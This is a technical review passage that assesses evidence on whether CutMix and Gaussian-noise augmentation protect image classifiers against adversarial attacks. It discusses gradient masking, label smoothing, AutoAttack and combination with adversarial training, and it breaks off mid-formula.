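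The edge of the picture often clips the patch. A 16 by 16 patch fits inside the picture only if its centre is at least eight pixels from every edge, which happens about a quarter of the time. Over all values of λ, clipping reduces the patch's average share of the picture from half to about 32%.

The choice of α also matters when comparing studies. With α = 0.2, about two-thirds of the draws of λ fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so most of the training images come almost entirely from one source image. With α = 1, a fifth of the draws fall in those ranges.

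CutMix adds almost no training time. *AGVBench* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of training methods for recognising people by the veins in their palms and fingers, measured 5.05 seconds per pass through the data with CutMix and 5.02 without. Unlike adversarial training, CutMix also improves accuracy on clean pictures. Yun and colleagues used it to raise the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from 76.3% to 78.6%, and to cut a larger network's error on CIFAR-10 from 3.85% to 2.88%.

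### Using more of the object

Researchers have suggested several reasons why this training might also protect against attacks. One is that when training images often show only part of a dog, the network has to learn to recognise more than the dog's face. If it uses the whole dog, an attacker might find it harder to fool the network by altering a few features.

CutMix seems to spread a network's attention. Yun and colleagues used the network's internal activity to draw a box around the object, and counted a success when the box overlapped well with the true box and the predicted class was correct. On a dataset of bird photographs, CutMix raised the success rate from 49.4% to 54.8%, while Mixup left it at 49.3%. CutMix also made an ImageNet network much better at recognising pictures with a blanked-out region.

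However, spreading the evidence over more pixels does not help against an L∞ attack. Suppose two linear classifiers give a picture the same score. One relies on 300 input values with weights of 0.1, and the other on 3,000 values with weights of 0.01. Blanking out 300 of the values a classifier relies on removes all the evidence from the first but only about a tenth from the second. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can shift the first score by 0.87 and the second by only 0.27. But FGSM at 8/255 shifts both by 0.94, because the absolute weights add up to 30 in each case. A network can therefore become more robust to missing regions, and even to L2 attacks, without becoming more robust to the L∞ attacks that most of these studies use.

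### Softer labels

The mixed labels may also matter, because they discourage extreme confidence. With an ordinary label, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network becomes more certain of the labelled class. With a label of 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat, the loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.75. Raising that probability to 0.99 would roughly double the loss, to 1.16.

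Much of CutMix's benefit to ordinary accuracy comes from the mixed labels. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, Yun and colleagues measured an error of 16.45% with plain training and 14.47% with CutMix. The error was 15.89% when they pasted patches as usual but gave each mixed picture only the label of its larger part.

It's less clear that softer labels make a network harder to attack. Confidence can fall because all the scores shrink, which doesn't move the boundary between the classes, just as halving the weights of a linear classifier doesn't. Softer labels help only if they also change the shape of the boundary, and the loss doesn't guarantee that.

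### The hidden penalty on gradients

The third argument is mathematical. The second-order expansion used for Gaussian noise also works for CutMix. The change to picture A is

δ = (1 − M) ⊙ (x_B − x_A)

which is zero outside the patch and equal to the difference between the two pictures inside it. The part of the loss that uses B's label works the same way, with everything outside the patch treated as a change to B.

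Averaging over noise removed the slope term and left only the squares of the changes to single values. Averaging over CutMix patches does neither. The slope term survives because, on average, the change pulls A towards the mean of the training pictures. The curvature term also includes pairs of different pixels, and the weight on a pair j and k depends on the probability that both fall inside the patch:

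E[(1 − M_j)(1 − M_k)]

A 16 by 16 patch in a 32 by 32 picture has a probability of about 0.25 of covering any given pixel well away from the edges. The probability that it covers two such pixels is about 0.23 if they are neighbours, 0.06 if they are 12 apart in the same row, and zero once they are 16 apart. Park, Yun and Chun (2022) showed in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* that mixing methods act as pixel-level penalties on the input gradients, and that CutMix's penalty depends on the distance between pixels while Mixup's does not. They concluded that training with these methods can make a network more robust than plain training.

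The form of the penalty also shows what CutMix leaves open. If the score is linear near the picture, the curvature term grows with

E[(Σ gⱼ·(x_B − x_A)ⱼ)²]

where g is the gradient of the score and the sum runs over the values inside the patch. This is the average squared effect of the whole patch on the score. Now take two neighbouring pixels with gradients of +0.01 and −0.01. Photographs mostly vary smoothly, so the difference between A and B is usually similar at both pixels, and the two effects cancel. CutMix barely penalises such a pattern. FGSM raises one pixel and lowers the other, so both effects add up in the attacker's favour. Gaussian noise does penalise the pattern, if only weakly, because it treats every value separately and the squares cannot cancel.

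The expansion is an even rougher approximation here than it was for noise. A 16 by 16 patch replaces 768 colour values. If the two pictures typically differ by 0.3 at each value, the patch moves the picture by an L2 distance of about 8.3, nearly 17 times the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10. At that distance, the omitted terms may well be larger than the retained ones.

All three arguments leave the same gap. Every pixel in a CutMix picture is an unaltered pixel from a real photograph, so the network never trains on small changes coordinated across the whole picture. The loss trains the network to respond sensibly when one object partly replaces another, but does not directly limit how it responds to a very small change to a clean picture in the direction that raises the loss most.

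### Labels that misstate the picture

The labels can also be inaccurate, because CutMix bases them on the area of each patch, which is only a rough guide to what the patch shows. A rectangle cut from a picture of a cat may contain only sofa, but CutMix will still label the combined image as partly cat.

In *OA-CutMix*, Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026) used a segmentation model, a program that outlines objects, to find the pixels belonging to the labelled object in each training picture. They then compared the usual CutMix label with the share of visible object pixels that came from each picture. The two differed by 21.5 percentage points on average.

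In 17% of the mixed pictures, the label gave weight to an object that was not visible at all. In 13.3%, the patch contained none of the object it was meant to add, and the label gave the missing class an average weight of 15.3%. In the other 3.7%, the patch completely covered the original object, but the label still gave its class an average weight of 45.4%. For the smallest fifth of objects, a third of the mixed pictures had such a label.

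Nauen and colleagues' remedy leaves the pictures alone and changes only the labels. If f_A and f_B are the amounts of each object still visible, picture A's class gets the weight

λ = f_A / (f_A + f_B)

For example, if 200 dog pixels and 50 cat pixels are visible, the label is 0.8 dog and 0.2 cat, regardless of the patch's size. A second version measures the visible part of each object as a fraction of that object's full size, so that large objects do not dominate the label. It raised average accuracy over six tests from 74.0% to 75.9% for vision transformers and from 75.3% to 76.3% for ResNets.

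These gains are on clean pictures, but the label errors also affect the arguments about robustness. When the patch shows only background, the mixed label trains the network to be less confident and to assign the remaining probability to a class the picture gives no evidence for, rather than to recognise a partly hidden object. Some of CutMix's effect may therefore come more from softening labels than from showing the network more of each object.

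### FGSM on ImageNet

The main evidence that CutMix works as a defence is one experiment in the original paper. Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet in four ways and attacked each network with white-box FGSM at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under attack as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.3% | 8.2% | 11% |
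| Cutout | 77.1% | 11.5% | 15% |
| Mixup | 77.4% | 24.4% | 32% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 31.0% | 39% |

The small rise in clean accuracy can't explain the large improvement from 8.2% to 31.0%. The softer labels may matter more than the missing regions, since Mixup, which mixes the labels but hides nothing, gained 16.2 points, while Cutout, which hides part of the object but leaves the label unchanged, gained only 3.3. However, Mixup also changes the images, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the labels from that of the image changes.

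Yun and colleagues tested CutMix against a single one-step attack, which is too narrow a test to support their conclusion that CutMix significantly improves robustness to adversarial attacks.

### Attacks transferred from other networks

Jeong, Cha and colleagues (2023), in *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation*, repeated the FGSM test and added PGD. They mainly wanted to know whether mixing more than two pictures would work better. Their extension of CutMix pastes a patch of a second picture into the first, then a patch of a third inside that patch. A further version centres each patch on the most salient point of its source picture, so the patch is more likely to show the object.

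Jeong and colleagues again used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They generated the FGSM examples with full access to the network. They generated the PGD examples on other networks, either a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start or the deeper ResNet-152. They call these PGD attacks grey-box and black-box, but both are transfer attacks.

| Training | White-box FGSM | PGD from another ResNet-50 | PGD from ResNet-152 |
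|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14.34% | 40.74% | 46.01% |
| CutMix | 40.89% | 43.38% | 51.06% |
| Three pictures | 32.90% | 43.63% | 51.73% |
| Three pictures, salient patches | 41.37% | 44.27% | 51.91% |

CutMix gains 26.6 points in the FGSM column, which supports the original finding. This isn't an independent replication, because Sangdoo Yun and Youngjoon Yoo co-wrote both papers. With the same network, attack and budget, plain training scores 8.2% in the original paper and 14.3% in this one, while CutMix scores 31.0% and 40.9%. These differences of 6 to 10 points on nominally the same test are a reason not to read much into smaller gaps elsewhere.

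Under transferred PGD, CutMix's advantage shrinks to 2.6 and 5.1 points. CutMix also raises accuracy on clean images by 2.3 points, which could account for most of the 2.6-point gain. Under the attack from the other ResNet-50, the CutMix network keeps 55% of its clean accuracy, compared with 53% for the plain network.

On the plain network, white-box FGSM does far more damage than PGD examples transferred from another network, as expected. On the CutMix network, the two attacks are almost level, at 40.9% and 43.4%. If CutMix had made the network much harder to fool, it should also have helped substantially against the transferred examples, which barely affected Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. More likely, a single gradient step is a poor way to find the CutMix network's adversarial examples. White-box PGD would have tested this directly, but the comparison does not include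 it.

Mixing in a third picture at random places lowered accuracy under FGSM by 8 points compared with CutMix, and centring the patches on salient points restored it. Jeong and colleagues suggest that random patches too often show only background, which makes more of the labels wrong and weakens the network against white-box attacks. Nauen and colleagues measured the same fault. The salient version beats ordinary CutMix by only half a point, so choosing better patches seems to do little more than undo the harm from the third picture.

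### Choosing patches by saliency

*Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) takes the idea of meaningful patches further. It measures each region's saliency by the size of the loss gradient there, then chooses which image to show in each region. It can also move the important parts of an image to places where they remain visible. The aim is to avoid mixed images in which a random rectangle covers the labelled object.

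Kim and colleagues report that their method gives better adversarial robustness than other mixing methods on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a smaller version of ImageNet, but those methods are a much weaker baseline than adversarial training. Their method can also train on adversarially perturbed pictures without extra computation, because it already computes the gradients to measure saliency. Any robustness gained that way comes from a form of adversarial training, so it is little evidence about the effect of mixing pictures.

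Later results for Puzzle Mix were worse. On one of the vein datasets in *AGVBench*, a ResNet-18 trained with it kept 6.7% accuracy under PGD, while a plainly trained one kept 30.5%. The datasets and budgets differ, so the two papers do not directly contradict each other, but well-chosen patches do not guarantee robustness.

### Noise and CutMix side by side

*AGVBench* is the most useful test of CutMix alone, because it includes white-box PGD and compares CutMix with noise on the same networks. Li and colleagues trained seven kinds of network from scratch with 30 augmentations. They ran FGSM and ten-step PGD on two palm-vein datasets, TJU600 and SCUT1100.

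The L∞ budget is only 0.2/255, a fortieth of the usual 8/255. No colour value can change by more than a fifth of one level, so saving the attacked picture in an ordinary image format would round the change away. Li and colleagues chose this budget because vein patterns have little contrast. The test measures how sensitive the networks are to very small changes in a picture, and a network that fails it would also fail at 8/255.

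CutMix used α = 0.2, so most mixed images came almost entirely from one source image. The only noise setting listed is p = 0.1, with no distribution or standard deviation, so the results may not apply to Gaussian noise in particular.

These are the results for ResNet-18 on TJU600:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85.55% | 40.93% | 30.45% |
| Noise | 85.17% | 53.98% | 49.55% |
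| Cutout | 87.38% | 32.80% | 16.05% |
| Mixup | 93.90% | 18.80% | 4.87% |
| CutMix | 92.97% | 51.53% | 28.13% |
| FMix | 93.13% | 42.58% | 16.30% |
| Puzzle Mix | 95.25% | 30.75% | 6.70% |
| Label smoothing | 94.88% | 75.18% | 70.37% |

CutMix raises accuracy under FGSM by 10.6 points over plain training, nearly as much as noise does, but under PGD the CutMix network does slightly worse than the plain one. Going from FGSM's single step to PGD's ten lowers accuracy by 4 points for the noise-trained network, 10 for the plain one and 23 for the CutMix one.

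Four other cut-and-paste methods in the benchmark, SaliencyMix, ResizeMix, GridMix and FMix (which cuts out irregular shapes instead of rectangles), also beat plain training under FGSM but do worse than it under PGD. If only FGSM had been tested, all five methods, including CutMix, would have looked like improvements.

Li and colleagues also blanked out increasingly large parts of the test images, and models trained with Cutout, CutMix or Puzzle Mix all performed well. But on the same dataset and network, all three methods did worse than plain training under PGD, so robustness to hidden regions did not extend to small changes across the whole image.

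Results for the other networks are more mixed. The table gives accuracy under PGD on both datasets.

| Network | TJU600, plain | TJU600, noise | TJU600, CutMix | SCUT1100, plain | SCUT1100, noise | SCUT1100, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.45% | 49.55% | 28.13% | 89.86% | 77.40% | 94.55% |
| MobileNetV2 | 39.68% | 48.07% | 17.73% | 83.75% | 88.25% | 90.13% |
| FVRASNet | 0.00% | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.14% | 57.20% | 9.67% |
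| AMPVNet | 15.93% | 10.47% | 13.08% | 85.27% | 85.38% | 89.84% |
| StarLKNet-S | 6.73% | 49.52% | 14.37% | 85.76% | 88.33% | 89.82% |
| ViT-S | 0.48% | 9.77% | 0.95% | 46.40% | 59.66% | 70.22% |
| Swin-T | 0.00% | 4.23% | 0.00% | 30.36% | 73.24% | 41.09% |

On TJU600, CutMix does better than plain training on three networks, worse on three and the same on one. Two of the three improvements are by less than a point. On SCUT1100, CutMix does better on all seven networks, so those results don't support Li and colleagues' description of mixing methods in general as vulnerable to attack. Their main example is Mixup on TJU600.

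Noise improves on plain training for six of the seven networks on each dataset. On SCUT1100, CutMix has higher accuracy under attack than noise on five networks, partly because it is more accurate before any attack. The vision transformer ViT-S, for instance, starts at 89.1% with CutMix and 72.4% with noise. Under PGD, it keeps 79% of its clean accuracy with CutMix and 82% with noise. Measured by the share of clean accuracy kept, noise does better than CutMix on five of the seven networks. The exceptions are AMPVNet, where the difference is under a point, and ResNet-18, where noise also lowered clean accuracy by 7.4 points.

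The tiny attack budget probably favours noise. In a three-channel image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L∞ attack at 0.2/255 can move a linear classifier's input by at most 0.30 along its weights. That is about six standard deviations of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05, similar to the Fashion-MNIST case at ε = 0.1, where noise training gave some protection. At the usual budget of 8/255, the attack could move the input by over 240 standard deviations. The advantage of noise in this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against attacks of ordinary size.

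Label smoothing, which leaves the images unchanged, gives the best result in the ResNet-18 table. It moves a little of the label from the true class to the others. On TJU600 it kept 70.4% accuracy under PGD, more than twice as much as plain training. Li and colleagues argue that Mixup is weak because its soft labels blur the boundaries between classes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because label smoothing also uses soft labels.

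The difference may arise because label smoothing trains the network to be moderately confident on clean images, which are the points an attacker starts from. CutMix does this on images that contain a patch from another image, so it affects the network near clean images only indirectly. Ten steps of PGD at such a small budget are not enough to show that label smoothing is a sound defence either, but the result suggests that CutMix's gains under FGSM may come as much from its soft labels as from its patches.

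## Why robustness to one gradient step can be misleading

CutMix networks resist FGSM well, but on some data they do worse than plain networks under PGD. A network is robust only if no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, but an attack can also fail because the gradient did not lead it to one that exists. This is called gradient masking, and it is common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that all claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

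### How a gradient can mislead

An overconfident network can leave the attacker with no gradient at all. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits z into probabilities p. For a picture of class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)·∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ·∇ₓzᵢ

As p_y approaches 1, the factor in front of every term approaches zero. With two classes whose logits differ by 10, the factor is about 0.00005. A small factor does not stop FGSM or L∞ PGD, which use only the sign of each gradient entry. But once the computer rounds an entry to exactly zero, its sign is also zero, and the attack does not change that pixel value.

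Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so 100 steps of PGD achieved little. They divided all the logits by a constant, which can't change which class scores highest. The network therefore had the same adversarial examples as before, but PGD became much better at finding them.

Soft labels discourage overconfidence, so they are unlikely to mask gradients in this way. They can instead leave the loss nearly flat around each picture. Small bumps then determine the sign of the gradient, and FGSM still moves every pixel value by the full ε. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits to a clean picture and its adversarial version. They reported that accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. According to the review *Adversarial Examples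 in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), later testers defeated this defence by running PGD for enough steps. They found that the loss surface was bumpier than in ordinary networks, with small gradients near the starting point.

A large, accurate gradient can also be unhelpful if the loss first rises in its direction but then falls.

### An example in one dimension

Suppose an attacker can change a single input value by an amount δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is

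L(δ) = 0.5 + 0.2δ − 0.6δ²  for δ ≥ 0

L(δ) = 0.5 + 0.2δ + 1.2δ²  for δ < 0

The network misclassifies the input when the loss exceeds 1. This happens whenever δ is below about −0.73, so adversarial examples fill 13% of the allowed range. The slope at δ = 0 is +0.2, so an attacker who takes one gradient step to raise the loss increases δ and moves away from them.

| Attack | Final δ | Final loss | Outcome |
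|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | Correct |
| FGSM | 1 | 0.10 | Correct |
| BIM, small steps | about 0.17 | 0.52 | Correct |
| PGD, one random start | −1 or about 0.17 | 1.50 or 0.52 | Misclassified in 46% of runs |
| PGD, five random starts | −1 if any run succeeds | 1.50 | Misclassified about 95% of the time |

FGSM takes its whole step to the right and lowers the loss, so the network gives the correct class a higher probability than before the attack. BIM climbs to a small peak near δ = 0.17 and then steps back and forth across it, so even a thousand more steps would make no difference.

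PGD can start on the other side of the loss minimum, which is at δ = −0.083. From any point to the left of the minimum, PGD follows the slope left to δ = −1, where the attack succeeds. This region covers 0.917 of the 2-unit range, or 46%. The probability that five independent starts all miss it is 0.54⁵, or about 5%.

BIM would also succeed with a much larger step. With a step of 2, clipping stops the first move at δ = 1. The slope there is −1, so the second move goes to δ = −1.

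If every test picture had this loss, FGSM and small-step BIM would both give a robust accuracy of 100%, even though the true robust accuracy is zero. Five restarts give an attacker a 95% chance of success here because nearly half the starting points work. If only 1% did, the attacker would need about 300 starts for the same chance.

### The dispute over soft labels and noise

Kannan and colleagues also introduced logit squeezing, which adds a penalty on large logits to the training loss. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, 2019) proposed logit squeezing and label smoothing as less compute-intensive replacements for adversarial training, provided the network also trains on Gaussian noise.

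Their argument starts from a linear approximation. The smallest L∞ change that turns class y into class k is roughly

ε_L = (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_k‖₁

where the denominator adds up the absolute differences between the two gradients. They found that adversarial training shrinks both the numerator and the denominator, but shrinks the denominator more. Label smoothing and logit squeezing shrink the logits directly, in the hope that the gradients will shrink even more.

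Label smoothing without noise doesn't protect a network against multi-step attacks. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, a label-smoothed network had 0% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, and a network trained with noise alone had about 12%. A network trained with both had 77%, compared with 93% for adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that noise extends the effect of the soft labels to points around the training images, where adversarial examples are.

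On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the combination seemed to match or beat adversarial training. The label smoothing was extreme, with a target of 0.145 for the true class and 0.095 for each of the other nine.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing and noise | 92.68% | 76.37% | 52.55% |
| Label smoothing and noise | 92.88% | 75.25% | 43.00% |
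| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 56.22% | 45.84% |

Going from one step to 20 costs the adversarially trained network 10 points, and the other two 24 and 32.

A year earlier, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested logit squeezing with Gaussian noise in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They first ran PGD with common settings, then with more and larger steps, and finally from 10,000 random starts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Perturbations were limited to 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and each test used 1,000 images.

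| Network | Common settings | More and larger steps | Many random starts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Logit squeezing looks better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under attacks with common settings, but it does worse under the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images and found many local peaks, where PGD can get stuck as BIM does in the example above.

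This does not directly refute Shafahi and colleagues, who used different networks, penalties and noise levels, and half the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10. They also tested one of their squeezed networks for masking. Nine random starts lowered its accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.9%, and a perturbation budget covering the full range of pixel values lowered it to zero. They took this as evidence that PGD was working properly.

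Their other results are less reassuring. When they raised the number of steps from 20 to 1,000, the same network's accuracy fell from 49.7% to 40.9%, and they concede that it is less robust than the adversarially trained network under such attacks. They varied the number of steps and restarts separately, whereas Mosbach and colleagues got their lowest figures by combining both with larger step sizes.

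The attacker's choice of loss also affected the measured accuracy. Instead of the cross-entropy, an attacker can maximise the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is the gap between the highest wrong logit and the true one. This switch lowered the accuracy of one heavily smoothed network from 46.8% to 19.3%, but changed that of the adversarially trained network by only about one point. The smoothed network was the same in both tests, so the cross-entropy attack had missed many of its adversarial examples, and the first figure was at least 27 points too high.

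Some evidence does support Shafahi and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, a squeezed network was still more accurate than an adversarially trained one after 200 steps of PGD, at 26.0% against 16.5%. On CIFAR-10, a squeezed network had 71% accuracy on seven-step PGD examples transferred from another network, compared with 63% for an adversarially trained one. However, the transferred examples came from an adversarially trained network, so they were probably more effective against the adversarially trained target.

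*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concluded that attacks can defeat label smoothing by using larger steps, restarts and different starting points. This casts doubt on its good result in the palm-vein benchmark. Noise and soft labels together may well give some real robustness, but the published figures overstate it.

### What this means for CutMix

Like these defences, CutMix uses soft labels and produces large accuracy gains under FGSM. On one palm-vein dataset, switching the attack from FGSM to PGD also reduced a CutMix network's accuracy far more than a plain network's. Such a gap may indicate gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under AutoAttack rose and fell together in networks that did not mask their gradients, but differed widely in some that did.

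Still, PGD found many of the CutMix network's adversarial examples, so the gradients at points away from the clean picture were useful. The direct evidence shows only that one step from the clean picture is a poor attack on this network, which is a mild form of the problem.

Masking is only an inference for the ImageNet results, because neither Yun and colleagues nor Jeong and colleagues report white-box PGD. The inference rests partly on related methods. *Manifold Mixup* (2018), which mixes the network's internal signals as well as the images, improved accuracy under FGSM but not significantly under PGD. *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) describes both Mixup and Manifold Mixup as not robust to multi-step attacks. Neither method pastes patches, so CutMix could behave differently.

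CutMix does not always cause masking, either. Rebuffi and colleagues tested a large CIFAR-10 network trained with both CutMix and adversarial training. Its accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew, and adding attack steps beyond about 50 did not lower it further. AutoAttack also gave results consistent with their own attacks. However, adversarial training may have kept the gradients useful, so this result does not show whether CutMix alone causes masking.

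### Checks that expose masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason.

| Check | Sign of masking |
|---|---|
| Compare FGSM with BIM or PGD | One step does more damage than many |
| Try a transfer attack | It does more damage than the white-box attack |
| Allow an unlimited budget | Some accuracy remains |
| Try 100,000 or more random points within the budget | One of them is adversarial where the gradient attack found nothing |
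| Raise ε | Accuracy does not fall |

The second check exposed the weakness of a defence called thermometer encoding, which converts each colour value into a row of zeros and ones. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, and a better white-box attack reduced it to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone.

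One label-smoothed network in Shafahi and colleagues' full results shows the first sign, because its accuracy is higher under 20-step PGD (33.9%) than under FGSM (2.0%). That row may contain an error, since the network's accuracy under every transferred attack is about 10%, the rate of random guessing.

Passing these checks does not prove that a defence is sound. An attack with an unlimited budget can defeat a network whose gradients mislead only near the clean picture. Random sampling works in one dimension, where adversarial examples fill 13% of the range, but in thousands of dimensions they can fill far too small a share to hit by chance. An attack that needs no gradients can also fall short. Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates slopes by comparing the network's outputs at nearby points. It left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, while PGD with restarts cut accuracy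 to 5.0%.

This is why Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks. For example, if the defence filters the picture first and the filter blocks the gradient, the attacker can run the filter as usual but compute the gradient as if the filter changed nothing. This gradient is only approximate, but over many steps it is often good enough.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack automates part of this work by running four attacks with fixed settings. A picture counts as correctly classified only if the model labels it correctly under all four.

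- The first attack is Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps. It starts with steps of twice the budget, and halves them when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss or when the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it returns to the best point so far.
- Another Auto-PGD attack uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
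- FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square areas of the picture, looks at the network's output and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

In the one-dimensional example, Auto-PGD succeeds even when it starts from the clean input. Its large first step takes it to δ = 1, where the slope is reversed, so it reaches δ = −1 by the third step.

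The scale-free loss, in its basic form, deals with overconfidence:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 12, 9 and 2, with the true class first, the loss is −0.3. Multiplying the logits by 10 leaves it at −0.3, while the factor (1 − p_y) in the cross-entropy gradient falls from about 0.05 to about 10⁻¹³.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but it can still miss adversarial examples. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) mentions earlier reports that AutoAttack overestimated robustness. It also describes networks with a denoising stage in front that kept 80–90% accuracy under standard PGD, although an attacker could break them completely.

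### The claim of 95.62% for noise and smoothing

Vyas and Kapadia (2024), in *Designing defensive techniques to handle adversarial attack on deep learning based model*, report an accuracy of 95.62%, one of the highest figures for a defence that includes Gaussian augmentation. They combine it with spatial smoothing, which replaces each pixel value with the median of the values around it. They tested three standard networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under FGSM, ten-step PGD and DeepFool.

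In the results, this is the score of a single network, AlexNet, on CIFAR-10 under PGD, although the paper's conclusion calls it an average across the networks. It is the highest of the six PGD scores for the combined defence, which average 93.8%. The results tables don't include an undefended network, accuracy on clean images or the budget for any attack. The discussion mentions an L2 limit of 132/255 without linking it to particular scores.

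Some of Vyas and Kapadia's scores are hard to believe. They report that ResNet-50 with the defence reaches 99.69% accuracy on ImageNet under FGSM, while Yun and colleagues measured 76.3% for a plainly trained ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet images. A defence should not raise accuracy 23 points above normal. Vyas and Kapadia may have used an easier set of images, or counted only those the network originally classified correctly, but in either case their figures can't be compared with ordinary robust accuracy.

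The results also fail two checks for masking. With Gaussian augmentation alone on CIFAR-10, VggNet has 67.24% accuracy under FGSM and 91.28% under PGD. If the budgets were equal, PGD's ten steps should do at least as much damage as FGSM's one. DeepFool normally has no budget and keeps moving until the prediction changes, so a working white-box version would leave almost no accuracy, but the combined defence keeps 86% to 92%.

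The most likely explanation is that the attacks did not take the defence into account. Vyas and Kapadia describe applying the defences to pictures that had already been attacked. If so, they tested whether smoothing can clean up adversarial examples computed on an undefended network. An adaptive attacker would include the smoothing in the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* did this to several image-cleaning defences, including JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, and reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest. The 95.62% figure is therefore almost no evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

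Combining noise with smoothing has since had a harder test. *A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters* uses Gaussian noise, a filter that smooths a picture but keeps its edges, and adversarial training. It reports second place under AutoAttack on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, with about 35% of the training computation of leading defences. That is much stronger evidence than the 2024 claim, but because the network also had adversarial training, its ranking does not show what noise and smoothing achieve alone.

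## Combining the augmentations with adversarial training

Neither augmentation comes close to replacing adversarial training at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, but adding either one to it takes almost no extra computation. For several years, researchers who tried such combinations found no gain. The best evidence of a gain is for CutMix, and that gain depends on a second technique, weight averaging.

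### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test images peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting. In plain training, by contrast, training for longer usually does not reduce test accuracy. Robust overfitting cannot be detected from clean accuracy, which keeps improving on both sets.

On CIFAR-10, Rebuffi and colleagues saw the decline begin soon after the point, two-thirds of the way through training, where they followed common practice and cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update) to a tenth. The usual remedy is early stopping, which means checking robust accuracy on held-out pictures during training and keeping the weights that scored best. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed it in 2020 and found that adding Cutout or Mixup gave no further improvement.

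When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 outside pictures to CIFAR-10's training set of 50,000, robust overfitting disappeared. This result is the main reason to expect CutMix to help. CutMix can make about 2.5 billion ordered pairs from 50,000 pictures, with many possible rectangles for each pair, so the network almost never sees the same picture twice. However, every pixel still comes from the same 50,000 photographs, so the mixed pictures contain less new information than outside pictures would.

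### Mixing before or after the attack

Adversarial training attacks each training picture before it updates the weights, and CutMix can come before or after that attack.

If CutMix comes first, the program pastes the patch, runs PGD on the mixed image and trains on the result, so the attack is computed for the image the network learns from. If the attack comes first, the program attacks images A and B separately, then pastes a patch of the attacked B into the attacked A. Every pixel change is still within the L∞ budget, but the combined change is no longer the most harmful one for the mixed image.

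For the linear classifier from earlier sections, with 3,072 inputs and a budget of 8/255, FGSM shifts the score by 0.96. The shift can be smaller when pictures A and B are attacked before they are mixed. Suppose they belong to different classes, so that the attack on A lowers the score and the attack on B raises it. If the patch from B covers a quarter of the mixed picture, the attack on the rest of A lowers the score by 0.72 and the attack on the patch raises it by 0.24. The net shift is 0.48, half of what an attack on the mixed picture could achieve.

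Mixing first has its own complication, which comes from the mixed label. Suppose the label is 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. The cross-entropy loss now rises if that probability goes even higher, so an attack that follows the gradient starts by making the network more confident in the picture's main class. Rebuffi and colleagues trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that avoids this problem. It minimises

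L(θ, x, y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

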